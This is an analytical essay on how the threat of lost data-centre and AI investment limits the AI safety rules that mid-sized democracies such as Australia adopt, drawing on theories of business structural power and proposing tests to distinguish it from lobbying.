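# How the Threat of Lost Investment Shapes AI Safety Policy in Mid-Sized Democracies

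## What does a mid-sized democracy risk when it regulates AI?

Countries such as Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea want to limit the harm that advanced artificial intelligence can do. They also want investment from the companies that build it, most of them American, but those companies can invest elsewhere. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese (2026), announced national standards for AI. He added that his government would not try to legislate for every possible risk, since that "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether".

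Albanese named no company and cited no threat, so the sentence is hard to interpret. It may describe a real limit on what Australia can do. It may equally be a respectable excuse for avoiding laws the government never wanted, a repetition of what lobbyists had told ministers, or a concession to Washington, which objects to foreign rules on American technology firms. In each case, the result would be the same: no law. The question is whether dependence on foreign investment by itself limits the safety rules that mid-sized democracies adopt (political scientists call this kind of influence structural power), how it does so, and how to tell its effect from that of lobbying or American trade pressure. The speech does not settle this, because Albanese also argued the reverse, that AI needs land and energy, so Australia "can set the terms".

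### Who depends on whom

A middle power is a country with real economic and diplomatic weight that does not host the leading AI developers. Lists vary. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, while Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) deals mainly with Europe, Japan and South Korea. The mid-sized democracies fit the definition imperfectly. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American, and South Korea builds serious models. Brookings reports that South Korea's science ministry credits the country with eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China.

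Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that hasn't changed can leave the frontier when more capable ones are released. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation, and all three are subject first to American law.

Mobile capital is investment whose owners can take it to another country, or credibly claim they can. The claim matters as much as the ability because a minister cannot see a company's list of alternative sites. A planned data centre is mobile, but a finished one mostly is not. Information Age's *Data centre builders abandon Sydney* (2026) attributes the departures to local policies and a power shortage, and Sean (2026), in *Australia Data Centre Pipeline*, counts 3.6 gigawatts (GW) lost from Sydney's pipeline while Melbourne's grew. But this shift between two Australian cities over permits and electricity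 does not show that a company would leave the country over a rule about testing models.

### What a government can ask of a developer abroad

The usual safety instruments rely on quite different means of enforcement when the developer's staff, servers and head office are all abroad.

| Instrument | What it asks of the company | What gives it force against a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Let a public body examine a model before launch | The developer's consent, or a ban on selling untested models locally |
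| Incident reporting | Tell a regulator about serious failures and misuse | Local customers or a local office; failures inside a foreign laboratory are hard to detect |
| Binding duties on developers | Assess and reduce risks, publish safety plans, face fines | Access to the local market |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before training or selling a model | Access to the local market for sales; nothing for training done abroad |
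| Conditions on data centres | Meet set terms before building or connecting to the grid | Direct control over land, power and planning approval |

The first four rely on the same sanction, exclusion from the market. This is awkward for a country of 27 million people, because exclusion takes away a small share of the developer's revenue but leaves the country's hospitals, banks and defence agencies without the tool.

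Conditions on data centres are the exception, because the government controls something the company needs and cannot get by appealing to another country's law. Their weakness is that, by default, they cover only the building. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has signed its first Australian data-centre lease, for a planned 2.16 GW campus that Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, expects to start operating in 2027. According to 李, in *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？*, a Chinese-language account of Reuters reporting, the campus will serve mainly for inference, which means running finished models for users. Training, where a model acquires its abilities, will happen elsewhere. A permit in Queensland can set how much water the campus uses, but it affects how models are developed only if the government makes that part of the deal.

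Safety commitments can arrive alongside investment, so the two do not always conflict. When Microsoft pledged A$25 billion to Australia in 2026, it also promised to work with the new Australian AI Safety Institute on testing advanced systems, and named companion chatbots as a topic. Industry minister Tim Ayres welcomed the money "on terms that work for Australians". The formal agreement, however, is a memorandum of understanding, which seldom creates legal duties. It aligns the company with five federal expectations for data centres, which Business News Australia's *Microsoft pledges a $25b investment on Australian data centre and AI buildout* lists as national interest, clean energy, water, skills and jobs, and local research. None of these concerns what a model can do, unless "national interest" is read very broadly.

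### The size of the gap

Private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, according to an estimate from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), cited by Brookings. The four mid-sized democracies together drew about $14.5 billion, roughly a twentieth as much.

| Country | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) | Total, 2013–25 (US$ billion) | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 |
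|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 757.3 | 1,953 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 34.1 | 172 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 19.6 | 79 |
| Australia | 2.5 | 6.5 | 38 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 10.8 | 59 |

Stanford HAI counts financing, such as venture capital, that goes into AI companies with more than $1.5 million in funding. This count shows where AI companies are, and so which governments have direct authority over them. It excludes the data centres that big cloud companies pay for from their own budgets, which are what middle powers mostly compete for.

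That second pool is larger. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own October forecasts for 2026 capital spending: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $135–145 billion at Meta and $170 billion at Microsoft, or $720–740 billion in all. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, points out that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. AI is driving the increase, though not all of the spending goes to AI.

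The promises to any one middle power look small next to these sums, but enormous to the country receiving them. Microsoft's A$25 billion (US$18 billion) pledge to Australia covers construction and operating costs to the end of 2029, and is about a tenth of what the company expects to spend worldwide in 2026 alone. Business News Australia puts the Microsoft and Amazon pledges to Australia together at A$45 billion over five years. Other countries are also competing for this investment, so a company that drops one can expect another to welcome it. The timeline in Stanford HAI's report lists pledges of $6.4 billion from Google to Germany for 2026–29, $17.5 billion from Microsoft to India, and more than $35 billion from Amazon to India by 2030.

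Much of the promised investment has not been built, though. Australia's data-centre pipeline grew by 5.2 GW in six months, by Sean's count, while companies switched on 0.1 GW. Oxford Economics valued the Australian projects already under way at more than A$75 billion and the proposed ones at A$195 billion, according to 新浪网's *AI算力需求助推澳洲数据中心扩张，在建拟建投资合计超2700亿澳元* (2026). The Anthropic campus is one of the proposed projects. MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) puts its value at A$32 billion and reports that it won federal environmental approval in November. Queensland's government then suspended its own decision for 60 business days to study the effects on power, water and infrastructure, according to Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026). The state would be unlikely to have done this if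 losing the investment were its main fear, at least on electricity and water, where voters see the cost on their bills.

Companies can also cancel projects for reasons unrelated to the host country. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year, and that Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13% in a day after its October results. If investors force these companies to cut back, some country will lose a data centre shortly after passing an AI law, and people will blame the law. However, Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand still exceeds supply, which should make the company less selective about where it builds.

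### What the money is supposed to bring

"Investment" in a minister's speech covers at least five different hopes, and a safety rule does not endanger them all equally.

Construction spending arrives first and is the easiest benefit to overstate, because much of a data centre's cost is equipment from abroad. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy and a supporter of the boom, has conceded that the direct business investment and jobs are modest, according to 商傳媒's *澳洲數據中心熱潮投資千億美元 AI效益與能源挑戰浮現* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Sydney Morning Herald*. He also said that a running data centre employs very few people. Microsoft cites an estimate by the consultancy EY-Parthenon that the company sustained the equivalent of more than 186,000 full-time Australian jobs in the 2025 financial year. That figure can only come from counting far more economic activity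 than the work inside the buildings, which is what Charlton describes, and it appears in the company's own announcement. His account is therefore the better guide to what one more data centre would add.

Tax revenue is also doubtful. The economist Saul Eslake and other sceptics in the same summary expect most of the profits to go overseas to foreign owners. Miners pay royalties on what they dig up, but data centres pay nothing comparable.

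Computing capacity is a more certain gain. Microsoft plans to expand its Australian footprint by more than 140% by the end of 2029, and local firms and agencies can run sensitive work on machines inside the country. But the owner decides who uses those machines and on what terms, so the country does not control this capacity in a crisis.

The last hope, access to the models, probably matters most. Charlton himself says the real benefit of data centres is the higher productivity and new industries they make possible elsewhere in the economy. But an Australian firm can already use a model running in Oregon, so most of that benefit depends on being allowed to use frontier models, and only loosely on hosting them. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over regulation, but he gives no example. The interruption that did occur came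 from a government. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 the American government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

A country that loses a data centre over a safety rule loses some construction work, a few permanent jobs, an uncertain amount of tax revenue and some useful computing capacity. Losing access to AI models would be far worse, but cancelling a data centre does not cause that. A minister who warns of missing out on investment "altogether" could mean any of these losses.

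### Would the rules have achieved anything?

All of this assumes that a middle power's safety rules are worth having, but Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks many are not. He disputes the belief, common among people who work on AI safety, that countries outside the United States and China can steer how frontier models are made.

He grants that, legally, a national law only sets conditions for entering the national market. But no company wants to build a separate model for each country, so a condition strict enough to matter in a vital market changes development everywhere, as its supporters hope. He argues that this method has stopped working. Its main example, the European Union's AI Act, has been delayed repeatedly, and he expects that whenever a provision becomes burdensome, a developer will use the American administration's help and its own economic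 weight to avoid it. Such rules succeeded when officials negotiated them quietly and nobody important was watching. Now heads of government follow AI closely, and Washington monitors anyone who regulates American companies.

Leicht argues that when safety advocates push middle powers to regulate the models anyway, governments stop listening to them on matters where they could help. A middle power has little leverage over the United States, and the advocates are asking it to use that leverage for a benefit shared by the whole world. Leicht would have them work instead on how AI is deployed: defences against criminals and terrorists who misuse it, protection for workers who may lose income to American companies, and a national strategy that takes the technology seriously. He reasons that a government that cannot regulate the models will have to pay for the defences.

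Leicht's evidence comes mostly from the European Union and the United Nations, and he describes no mid-sized country that enforced a binding duty on a frontier developer and failed. This gap helps his argument more than it hurts it, because Australia or Canada is unlikely to manage alone what the EU cannot do with its far larger market. I find him persuasive on licensing and on any rule that would force a company to train its models differently. His argument is weaker against incident reporting and testing rules, which require information but no change to training. A country that wants to defend its hospitals against misuse needs to know what the models can do. Leicht doubts that Europe's transparency rules add much to SB 53, California's transparency law, but reports under SB 53 go to California rather than to governments abroad.

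Using his argument to dismiss the problem of lost investment is also somewhat circular. He thinks middle powers lack leverage partly because companies can use their economic weight against any rule that constrains them. That is the effect in question, and he treats it as settled, though not permanent. He allows that middle powers might one day influence development again if they first built up their own strength.

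If he is right, a government that drops a frontier rule to please investors gives up little safety, because the rule would have failed anyway. The damage would come from dropping the rules he favours. Some of those, such as better cyber-defence, place no burden on foreign developers, so they give them no reason to leave. Others, such as duties on companion chatbots or liability for harm to users, fall on the same few companies that are choosing where to build.

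## What is structural power, and how does it differ from lobbying?

Structural power is the influence business has because governments depend on its investment, whether or not it lobbies. Political scientists call the influence a company wins by deliberate political action, such as meetings, donations, advertising and hiring former officials, instrumental power. If a government drops a planned duty on companion chatbots, the companies that make them may have spent months lobbying against it, which would be instrumental power. But the companies may have done nothing, and ministers may have dropped the duty because they expected one of them to put its next data centre in another country. That would be structural power.

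Structural and instrumental power need different remedies. A register of lobbyists, a cap on donations or a ban on hiring recent ministers can reduce instrumental power, but none of these would reassure a minister who fears losing a construction project. To reduce structural power, a government has to find other investors, make it harder for the investor to leave, or agree on common rules with the countries competing for the same money.

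### Why officials might give way unprompted

The Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He and his colleague Robert Dahl had earlier helped to found pluralism, the theory that public decisions come out of constant bargaining among interest groups, and that people whose interests go unheard will soon form a group of their own. By 1977, as Blokland recounts in *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom had concluded that business did not fit the theory.

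Lindblom started from the decisions of company managers, who choose where to put a factory, which technology to use, how to organise the work and how much to invest. These choices shape a country's economy. Customers have only a veto, since they can refuse a product after a company has decided to make it. Similarly, governments can forbid a company to do something, but they can't easily order it to build. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007), a summary of Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison", stresses this point. Nobody can compel people to invest, hire or cut prices, so governments have to induce them. The inducements include subsidies, tariffs, tax rebates and publicly funded research, according to a 1978 review of Lindblom's book in The New York Review of Books.

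Voters blame governments for unemployment and slow growth, so officials who want to be re-elected need companies to keep investing. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. No party would do it, even if many voters liked the idea, because employers would cut jobs, some would move abroad, and the party would take the blame. Employers don't have to conspire. Each looks at its own costs, and thousands of separate decisions add up to a punishment that nobody planned, a constraint Lindblom compared to a prison.

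The party acts on its forecast, so it matters less here that economists dispute how many jobs a moderate rise in the minimum wage eliminates. Officials show anticipatory restraint when they drop or weaken a rule because they expect investors to react, before any investor has done so. This leaves researchers very little evidence, with no letter, donation or cancelled project to find. In *The Structural Power of Business*, Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016) raise a related problem, which is how to establish that power is shaping people without their noticing when nobody can observe it directly. They leave the answer to another paper.

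Lindblom did not think business always wins. Marsh and colleagues report that he once called himself a ".4 pluralist", because governments control policy and have a legitimacy that companies lack. He treated direct political spending as a separate source of business power. Mobil Oil, for example, paid for an advertisement in *The New York Times* that attacked his book.

Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla, Elon Musk's company, built in Brandenburg, a thinly populated state in eastern Germany. To get it, the authorities had to change zoning plans, clear 300 hectares of forest, build roads and move a railway station two kilometres. In a neighbouring state that missed out, people quarrelled publicly over whose fault it was. Brandenburg's economy minister told an interviewer that Musk had promised to respect German labour law, which puzzled one reader because the law applied to him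 anyway. Despite the ministers' eagerness, Tesla still had to go through the permit process. It worked on provisional permits while officials completed environmental tests and heard objections from residents, and the plant opened in March 2022, eight months late.

Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from Marxism. His 1977 essay "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", reprinted in *Revising state theory* (Block, 1987), was written against fellow Marxists who saw the state as the capitalists' tool. He argued that capitalists understand their own businesses but have little idea what keeps the whole system running. The people who run the government, whom he calls state managers, have to worry about that, and they have selfish reasons to do so. A slump reduces the taxes and loans that pay for the state, and it turns the public against whoever is in charge. Because private investors largely determine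 how active the economy is, they hold a collective veto over policy.

In Block's account, investors respond to business confidence, the sum of every firm's judgement about a country's political and economic climate. Firms consider whether taxes will rise, whether workers are restive and whether officials interfere. These judgements are crude, and confidence can rise after a military coup simply because order has returned. Foreign companies, bankers and currency traders also judge the country this way.

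Block illustrates the mechanism with an imaginary left-wing government, a composite of several real ones, including Salvador Allende's in Chile. It wins an election and announces large reforms. Currency traders expect inflation and sell. The government can calm them by retreating, or it can press on and impose controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. The controls alarm domestic firms, which stop investing. Jobs disappear, goods run short, and the government loses its majority or the next election or, in the worst case, the army overthrows it. Hostile editorials and some plotting usually accompany these events, but Block thinks the government would fall even without them, and he calls lobbying and donations "the icing on the cake".

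This scenario fits AI safety rules badly. Block's veto depends on investment falling across a whole economy, whereas a duty to let officials test a model before launch affects a handful of foreign developers. An Ontario brewery has no reason to cancel an expansion over it, and investors seem unlikely to sell the Canadian dollar. Some investors might take the rule as a sign of worse to come. But ministers who worry about AI investment mostly worry about specific companies' projects, so any structural power here is much narrower than the kind Block described, and depends on how much those projects matter to the government.

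Block also thinks the veto lapses in major wars, when the state directs much of the economy and controls the movement of capital, and in depressions, when investment has already collapsed and so the threat of withholding it means little. He used these exceptions to explain why governments have grown so much since 1900 despite the hostility of business.

### If business is so powerful, why does it lose?

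David Vogel (1987) thought the idea of a privileged position for business was unnecessary. In *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power*, he argued that Lindblom exaggerated how much investment decisions affect an economy's performance. In his notes he cites a figure from *The Economist* that companies with 20 or fewer employees created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. This does little to weaken Lindblom's argument, which counts small firms' decisions as well as large ones. It counts more against the idea that one large company can win concessions by threatening to harm a whole economy, and the fear of losing a single data-centre developer comes close to that idea.

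Vogel also thought Lindblom underestimated politicians' ability to steer business decisions. This objection has some force for AI, as Queensland showed when it postponed its decision on Anthropic's campus.

He was less convincing when he argued that business people are like other workers in needing inducements to do their work. Nurses need them too, but to withhold their labour they have to organise, vote and picket, and the public can see who is responsible. An investor can go elsewhere without doing any of this, and often nobody in the host country learns that the investor had considered coming.

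Vogel concluded that business has considerable power, but that ordinary interest-group analysis can account for it. On this view, which Vogel (1987) describes in *The new political science of corporate power* as the position of one of two rival camps, business power rises and falls with public opinion, the state of the economy, companies' political skill and the strength of their opponents.

Other critics pointed out that governments in market economies differ enormously in how far they intervene, which suggests that markets leave them considerable room to choose policy. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, accept the criticism but keep the theory by treating structural power as something that varies. It is strong when officials believe the threat of disinvestment, and they have less reason to believe a company whose assets are hard to move (hence the "obsolescing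 bargain", in which the host government gains bargaining power once the company has invested). A rule also has to threaten profits, so officials have little to fear if companies can comply cheaply or gain something in return. Companies also differ among themselves, so a rule that hurts one developer may help its rival.

Hacker and Pierson argue that even a strong fear of lost investment works only as a signal. It can push an issue up the agenda or rule out an option, but it gives a government no guidance on what to write in the law, so companies that care about the wording have to lobby. A researcher who studies only the fight over wording will therefore miss most of the structural effect. Suppose a parliament debates whether developers must publish the results of voluntary tests, and safety campaigners win the vote. The campaigners look influential, but they may have wanted licensing, which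 no minister was willing to propose for fear of losing investment.

Hacker and Pierson tested their version on the United States before the New Deal, the reforms Franklin Roosevelt began in 1933. States then made most social policy, and companies could move between states far more easily than between countries. If fear of losing business was holding states back, reforms that cost employers little should have passed and expensive ones should have failed.

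That is roughly what happened. Workers' compensation for accidents spread quickly after 1910, and employers wanted it. The National Association of Manufacturers polled 25,000 of them that year, and 95% were in favour. By contrast, only six states had old-age pension laws by 1929, and these reached about 1,000 people nationwide. No state had passed compulsory insurance for old age, sickness or unemployment. Fifteen states passed minimum wages for women, but these were overwhelmingly states with little industry.

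Between 1902 and 1927, state and local spending on education and highways rose from $475 million to $4.3 billion, while the share going to public welfare fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, so the states were not opposed to spending in general. Reform was easier where the local economy was isolated, as on the Pacific coast. Reformers also put great effort into model laws and interstate agreements, even though these were very unlikely to succeed. This makes sense if they thought a state that acted alone would lose business.

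The evidence is good, but it doesn't rule out lobbying as a cause. Employers' organisations fought hard against pensions and social insurance, and Hacker and Pierson themselves quote a historian who blames those organisations for the failure of pension reform. The Great Depression doesn't separate the effects of structural power and lobbying either. Power over social policy moved to Washington, where companies could no longer play one state against another, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. But the Democrats won huge majorities in the same years, so business lost its political allies at about the same time as its threat to leave. Hacker and Pierson say both losses mattered, but we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

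Tasha Fairfield, who studies taxation in Latin America, puts more weight on what policymakers believe. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, agrees that capital mobility matters but argues that structural power affects a reform only if officials expect it to hurt investment. Economists may disagree about whether it will, so officials can easily be wrong. A company has as much influence over a minister who wrongly expects it to leave as over one who is right.

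Fairfield's case is Chile, where the business owners who make up the richest 1% received at least 22% of national income and paid an average effective tax rate of about 15%. In 2014 President Michelle Bachelet proposed a large tax reform to pay for education. Business leaders warned of lost investment and jobs, and the government gave way on core parts of the bill. A student leader complained that any slowdown would happen only because those same business leaders had stopped investing. The mass student protests of 2011 and 2012 had nonetheless broken the implicit veto that business had long held over tax policy. Fairfield thinks business later won its concessions because nobody was mobilising for the reform while politicians negotiated it. She also notes, citing Culpepper and others, that officials may listen more to voters on issues the public is watching.

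The rescue of the banks after 2008 revived academic interest in structural power. *How does business power operate* reports that highly abstract arguments about whether "capital rules" had pushed the subject to the margins, and that the new work examined specific relationships, such as those involving particular firms. Pepper Culpepper led much of this work. In *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, Culpepper (2016) argues that governments need companies to invest and companies need access to markets that governments regulate, so structural power is neither automatic nor certain to prevail. The largest banks in the American market, for example, earn most of their money there, so they need the American government's goodwill as much as it needs them.

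Most middle powers are in a weaker position than that. A frontier developer that earns a small share of its revenue in Australia can risk upsetting the Australian government, at least until it has a campus there that needs a grid connection. But how easily a company can leave depends partly on what governments do. Duck of Minerva's *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016), a post on an international-relations blog, calls the ability to shape these exit options "structuring power". If Australia, Canada and Britain all adopted the same testing duty, a developer could not avoid it by moving a project from one to another.

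### Does a variable still count as structural?

In *Structural Power without the Structure*, Manolis Kalaitzake (2022) separates the "traditional" theory of Lindblom and Block from a "new" one that he thinks has lost something important. He takes the new theory's main authors to be Culpepper, Cornelia Woll, and Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor (who have also written on Australia's mining tax). These scholars hold that structural power varies with context, that companies and officials use or resist it deliberately, and that its strength depends on what people believe.

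Kalaitzake argues that the older theory explains why capitalist countries rarely consider certain policies at all, while the newer one explains why a government picks one of the policies that remain. Someone who explains outcomes by comparing countries will notice how they differ but may overlook a limit they all share. He also wants to keep the idea that the mechanism is automatic, so that in some conditions officials' beliefs make no difference, and capital can leave a country even if its finance minister does not believe in capital flight. He considers both theories useful but thinks that adopting one means giving up part of the other, and he prefers the older.

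If no mid-sized democracy licensed frontier models, comparing them would show no link between licensing and the fear of losing investment, even if that fear were the reason in every country. Other causes would produce the same uniformity. Licensing may be a poor policy for a middle power, as Leicht argues, or Washington may have warned these countries against it. When a theory predicts the same result everywhere, comparing countries cannot show whether it or one of these other explanations is correct.

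The variable version is more useful for studying particular safety rules because its predictions can be tested. It predicts that governments will concede more to a company with good alternatives than to one without, and more on an expensive rule than on a cheap one. It can also keep more of the original idea than Kalaitzake's title suggests. In Hacker and Pierson's account, officials still hold back without prompting and options are still dropped before anyone debates them, but the strength of the effect varies.

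His complaint applies better to "strategic" structural power, an idea Culpepper and Reinke developed for banks that earn much of their profit abroad. Such a bank has a real advantage because it can ignore a regulator's threats, but when it deliberately uses that freedom in negotiations, it is acting very much like a lobbyist.

### When the lobbyist's message is an investment warning

Companies regularly tell governments that a new tax or rule will cost investment. Officials don't always believe them, and Fairfield argues that instrumental power helps explain when they do. A company with access to the media, technical expertise or close relationships with ministers is more likely to persuade officials that the danger is real, and can even create a fear they did not have before. An AI developer has a particular advantage because its engineers may understand the cost of a testing rule much better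 than anyone in the ministry.

Companies can also use investment as a political tool. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, a study of the Obama administration, describes deliberate investment strikes, in which large banks and corporations held back investment while demanding changes in policy. At other times, according to the study, a hint of falling confidence or some talk about jobs was enough. Lindblom and Block described a similar reaction, but here it was deliberate.

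An exit threat therefore involves both structural and instrumental power. Making it is a deliberate political act, but it has force only because the company controls something the government wants. One way to separate the two is to imagine a company with nothing to build holding the same meeting, with the same contacts and slides. If ministers would have ignored that company, the force came from the investment. If they would have given way anyway, because they trusted the company's experts or hoped for a job there later, it came from instrumental power. Most real cases probably involve both.

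### Four tests

The tests below work only if the government wanted the rule in the first place. Hacker and Pierson warn that a policy that suits business does not prove business influence, since governments and companies can want the same thing. If Albanese never wanted a general AI law, he gave up nothing by citing the risk to investment. Election promises, consultation papers and draft bills are the best evidence of what a government wanted before it retreated.

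1. Did officials cite investment before anyone lobbied? This test needs dated documents: cabinet papers, impact assessments, internal emails, ministers' diaries and lobbying registers. In the American states, official commissions repeatedly gave the danger to the local economy as their reason for deferring social reform. The order of events can mislead, though. Registers miss phone calls and the work of trade associations, and an official who raises the danger unprompted may have absorbed it from years of earlier lobbying. Early lobbying does not rule out structural power either, because a company may start its campaign when it sees that ministers are already nervous. And an option that everyone thought hopeless may never have produced a document at all.

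2. Did the concession follow the size of the exit option or the size of the campaign? Here a researcher needs several companies, rules or countries to compare, with some measure of how easily each company could build elsewhere and of how much lobbying it did. The most useful cases are those where the two come apart, such as a company with a large planned project that barely lobbied, or a noisy one with nothing to invest. They often don't come apart, because a company with a lot to build also tends to have a lot to spend on lobbyists. A company whose exit threat is strong enough may also save itself the trouble of a campaign, as Hacker and Pierson point out, and a careless observer could then credit a very small campaign with a very large result. The company's real list of alternative sites is usually secret, so the researcher has to find out what officials believed about it.

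3. Did rules without a lobby against them also weaken? This requires a list of all the AI rules a government considered in a given period, including those it never put into a bill, with a record of who opposed each. If ministers softened rules that would have cost mobile investors money, although nobody had campaigned against them, structural power becomes more likely. But governments drop rules for many reasons, including lack of time, a general dislike of regulation and pressure from Washington. The list therefore also has to include rules that cost investors nothing. The American states passed a version of this test, because they gave welfare a shrinking share of their budgets while spending heavily on roads and schools. If a government weakened everything, investors are not the obvious explanation.

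4. Would the outcome be the same without the firm's political spending? Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence has to come from a similar country where the company planned to invest but hardly lobbied, or from a moment when its political access suddenly shrank, for instance after a scandal. Both comparisons are fragile. Countries differ in many ways, and a scandal that embarrasses lobbyists may also make voters demand tougher rules. The Depression shows how easily two causes can change together. It also helps to reverse the question and ask what happens when the investment disappears but the lobbyists remain. If a company cancelled its project for lack of cash, and ministers then revived the rule they had shelved while the company was still campaigning against it, that would be strong evidence that the investment had been holding them back.

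## When does a threat to withhold investment work?

A company that dislikes a new rule can argue against it or take its money elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit, and applied the terms to anyone unhappy with an organisation they belong to or buy from. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* assumes that leaving usually costs nothing, while complaining takes time, effort and perhaps money. That fits a shopper who switches brands, but for an AI developer leaving is often more expensive, since moving a half-built campus costs far more than meeting a minister. Companies therefore tend to combine the two in an exit threat, which is a complaint backed by the possibility of leaving.

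Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, traced the debate about mobile capital to the eighteenth century. Montesquieu welcomed mobile capital because merchants could send their wealth abroad by bill of exchange without leaving a trace, so rulers gained nothing from sudden seizures and had to govern better. Adam Smith noted that a landowner can't hide a field or take it to another country, but an owner of capital can keep its amount secret and move it somewhere with lighter taxes. Mobility and secrecy still matter in a negotiation, because mobility lets a company leave and secrecy keeps the government from finding out whether it would.

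Hirschman thought that by the 1970s capital often left countries whose governments planned to tax the rich or share out growth more equally, and that its owners used flight to "parry, fight off, and perhaps veto such reforms". He expected this threat to be weakest in the largest countries, where owners feel they have nowhere else to go and try to influence public opinion and policy instead. If he was right, we would expect AI companies to rely more on lobbying in Washington and more on exit threats in Canberra or Ottawa. This is only a rough guide, because Hirschman conceded that his model did badly on an important group of small countries. He was also thinking mainly of wealthy citizens moving their own money abroad, which is much quicker than relocating a data centre.

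### Taxes in force and taxes to come

The theories of Lindblom and Block imply that no government can take much from the owners of capital without losing investment. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to check whether a government could shift consumption towards wage earners without the owners of capital investing less. In the model, investment is private, and the government can use taxes and transfers to change how much each group consumes.

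Once the right taxes and transfers are in place, virtually any division of consumption is compatible with continued private investment, so the theory that the state depends on capital is false as a claim about a settled system. But the same policies do reduce investment when owners expect them and the government has not yet introduced them. The state may therefore depend on capital while it is changing the rules, even if it does not afterwards.

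A later article, *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995), identifies a suitable tax, one on uninvested profits. A hypothetical example shows why such a tax can leave investment unchanged. An owner has 100 in profit and can either take it out now or reinvest it and take out 110 next year. With a 50% tax on whatever owners take out, the choice is between 50 now and 55 next year. Waiting still pays 10% more, so the tax gives no reason to invest less. But if there is no tax this year and the owner expects the 50% tax next year, the choice is between 100 now and 55 later, and the owner takes the money out before the government has collected anything. Once the tax is in force and stable, the choice is again between 50 now and 55 next year.

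Wallerstein and Przeworski then let capital cross borders freely in their model. They concluded that this mobility tightens the limit on capital taxes only when investors expect future taxes to rise, although many people blamed mobility for the fall in capital tax rates since 1975.

Companies react more strongly to expected changes when they can easily alter their plans. *Investment Tax Incentives and Frequent Tax Reforms* (1988) analysed American corporate investment incentives from 1953 to 1986 and found that expected tax changes significantly affected the incentive to invest only if adjusting investment was cheap. In that case, the expectation could also bring investment forward. The incentive to invest was strong in 1986 because investors expected a reform to make new investment less attractive soon.

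These results apply only partly to AI safety. A tax on uninvested profits shrinks when the owner invests more, but a duty to test AI models does not, so the economic model doesn't show that a safety rule in force is harmless to investment. The finding about expectations should still apply, because it assumes only that investors look ahead. A government that consults on an AI law for three years without saying what the law will contain could discourage more building than the finished law would.

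### What changes once the money is spent

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated Harvard's research project on multinational companies, examined the problem after the company has arrived. According to Eden's *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) treated conflict between multinationals and states as inevitable, because a company operates globally and answers to shareholders while a state answers to citizens inside its borders. The book also introduced the obsolescing bargain.

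Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe how a host country gains bargaining power over a foreign company. At the start, the company can choose among several countries or has skills the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. The company then builds something it cannot move, such as a mine. Over the years, officials come to think the country is getting less out of the deal, especially if the mine earns far more than anyone expected and the profits go abroad. Local firms may also learn enough to replace the foreign company. The government then makes new demands, which can range from higher taxes to expropriation.

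The nationalisations of the early 1970s fit this account, though even then some companies could protect themselves. Chile nationalised the American copper company Kennecott in 1971 and paid it nearly full compensation, because Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and got nothing.

The theory did much worse outside mining and oil. Manufacturers mostly held on to the terms they had negotiated, especially in high-technology industries. In Mexico's car industry, the government had the most bargaining power when foreign carmakers first entered, because they wanted Mexican customers. The carmakers gained power afterwards, as they became tied to local suppliers and dealers and kept promising new technology.

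The closest case to the present one is Canada's National Energy Program, a federal attempt in the early 1980s to take more control of the oil industry. According to the account that Eden and colleagues cite, the multinationals defeated it by moving their rigs out of Canada, cancelling new investments and getting the American government to take their side. The companies couldn't move their wells, but they could move the rigs and stop drilling new ones. Because they used all these tactics in the same dispute, we can't tell whether the lost investment would have been enough without the American government's support.

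Many scholars of international business concluded that Vernon's obsolescing bargain was no longer useful, since governments now compete to attract foreign companies and seldom impose worse terms on them later. Eden and colleagues kept the idea of bargaining power but replaced the single entry deal with repeated negotiations over many policies. The original version has since returned in discussions of AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), on what AI means for developing economies, applies it to data centres and chip factories. After a company has built one, the government can raise the agreed tax rate, reopen the terms for land or power, or require companies to keep data in the country.

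### An invented example: when would the company leave?

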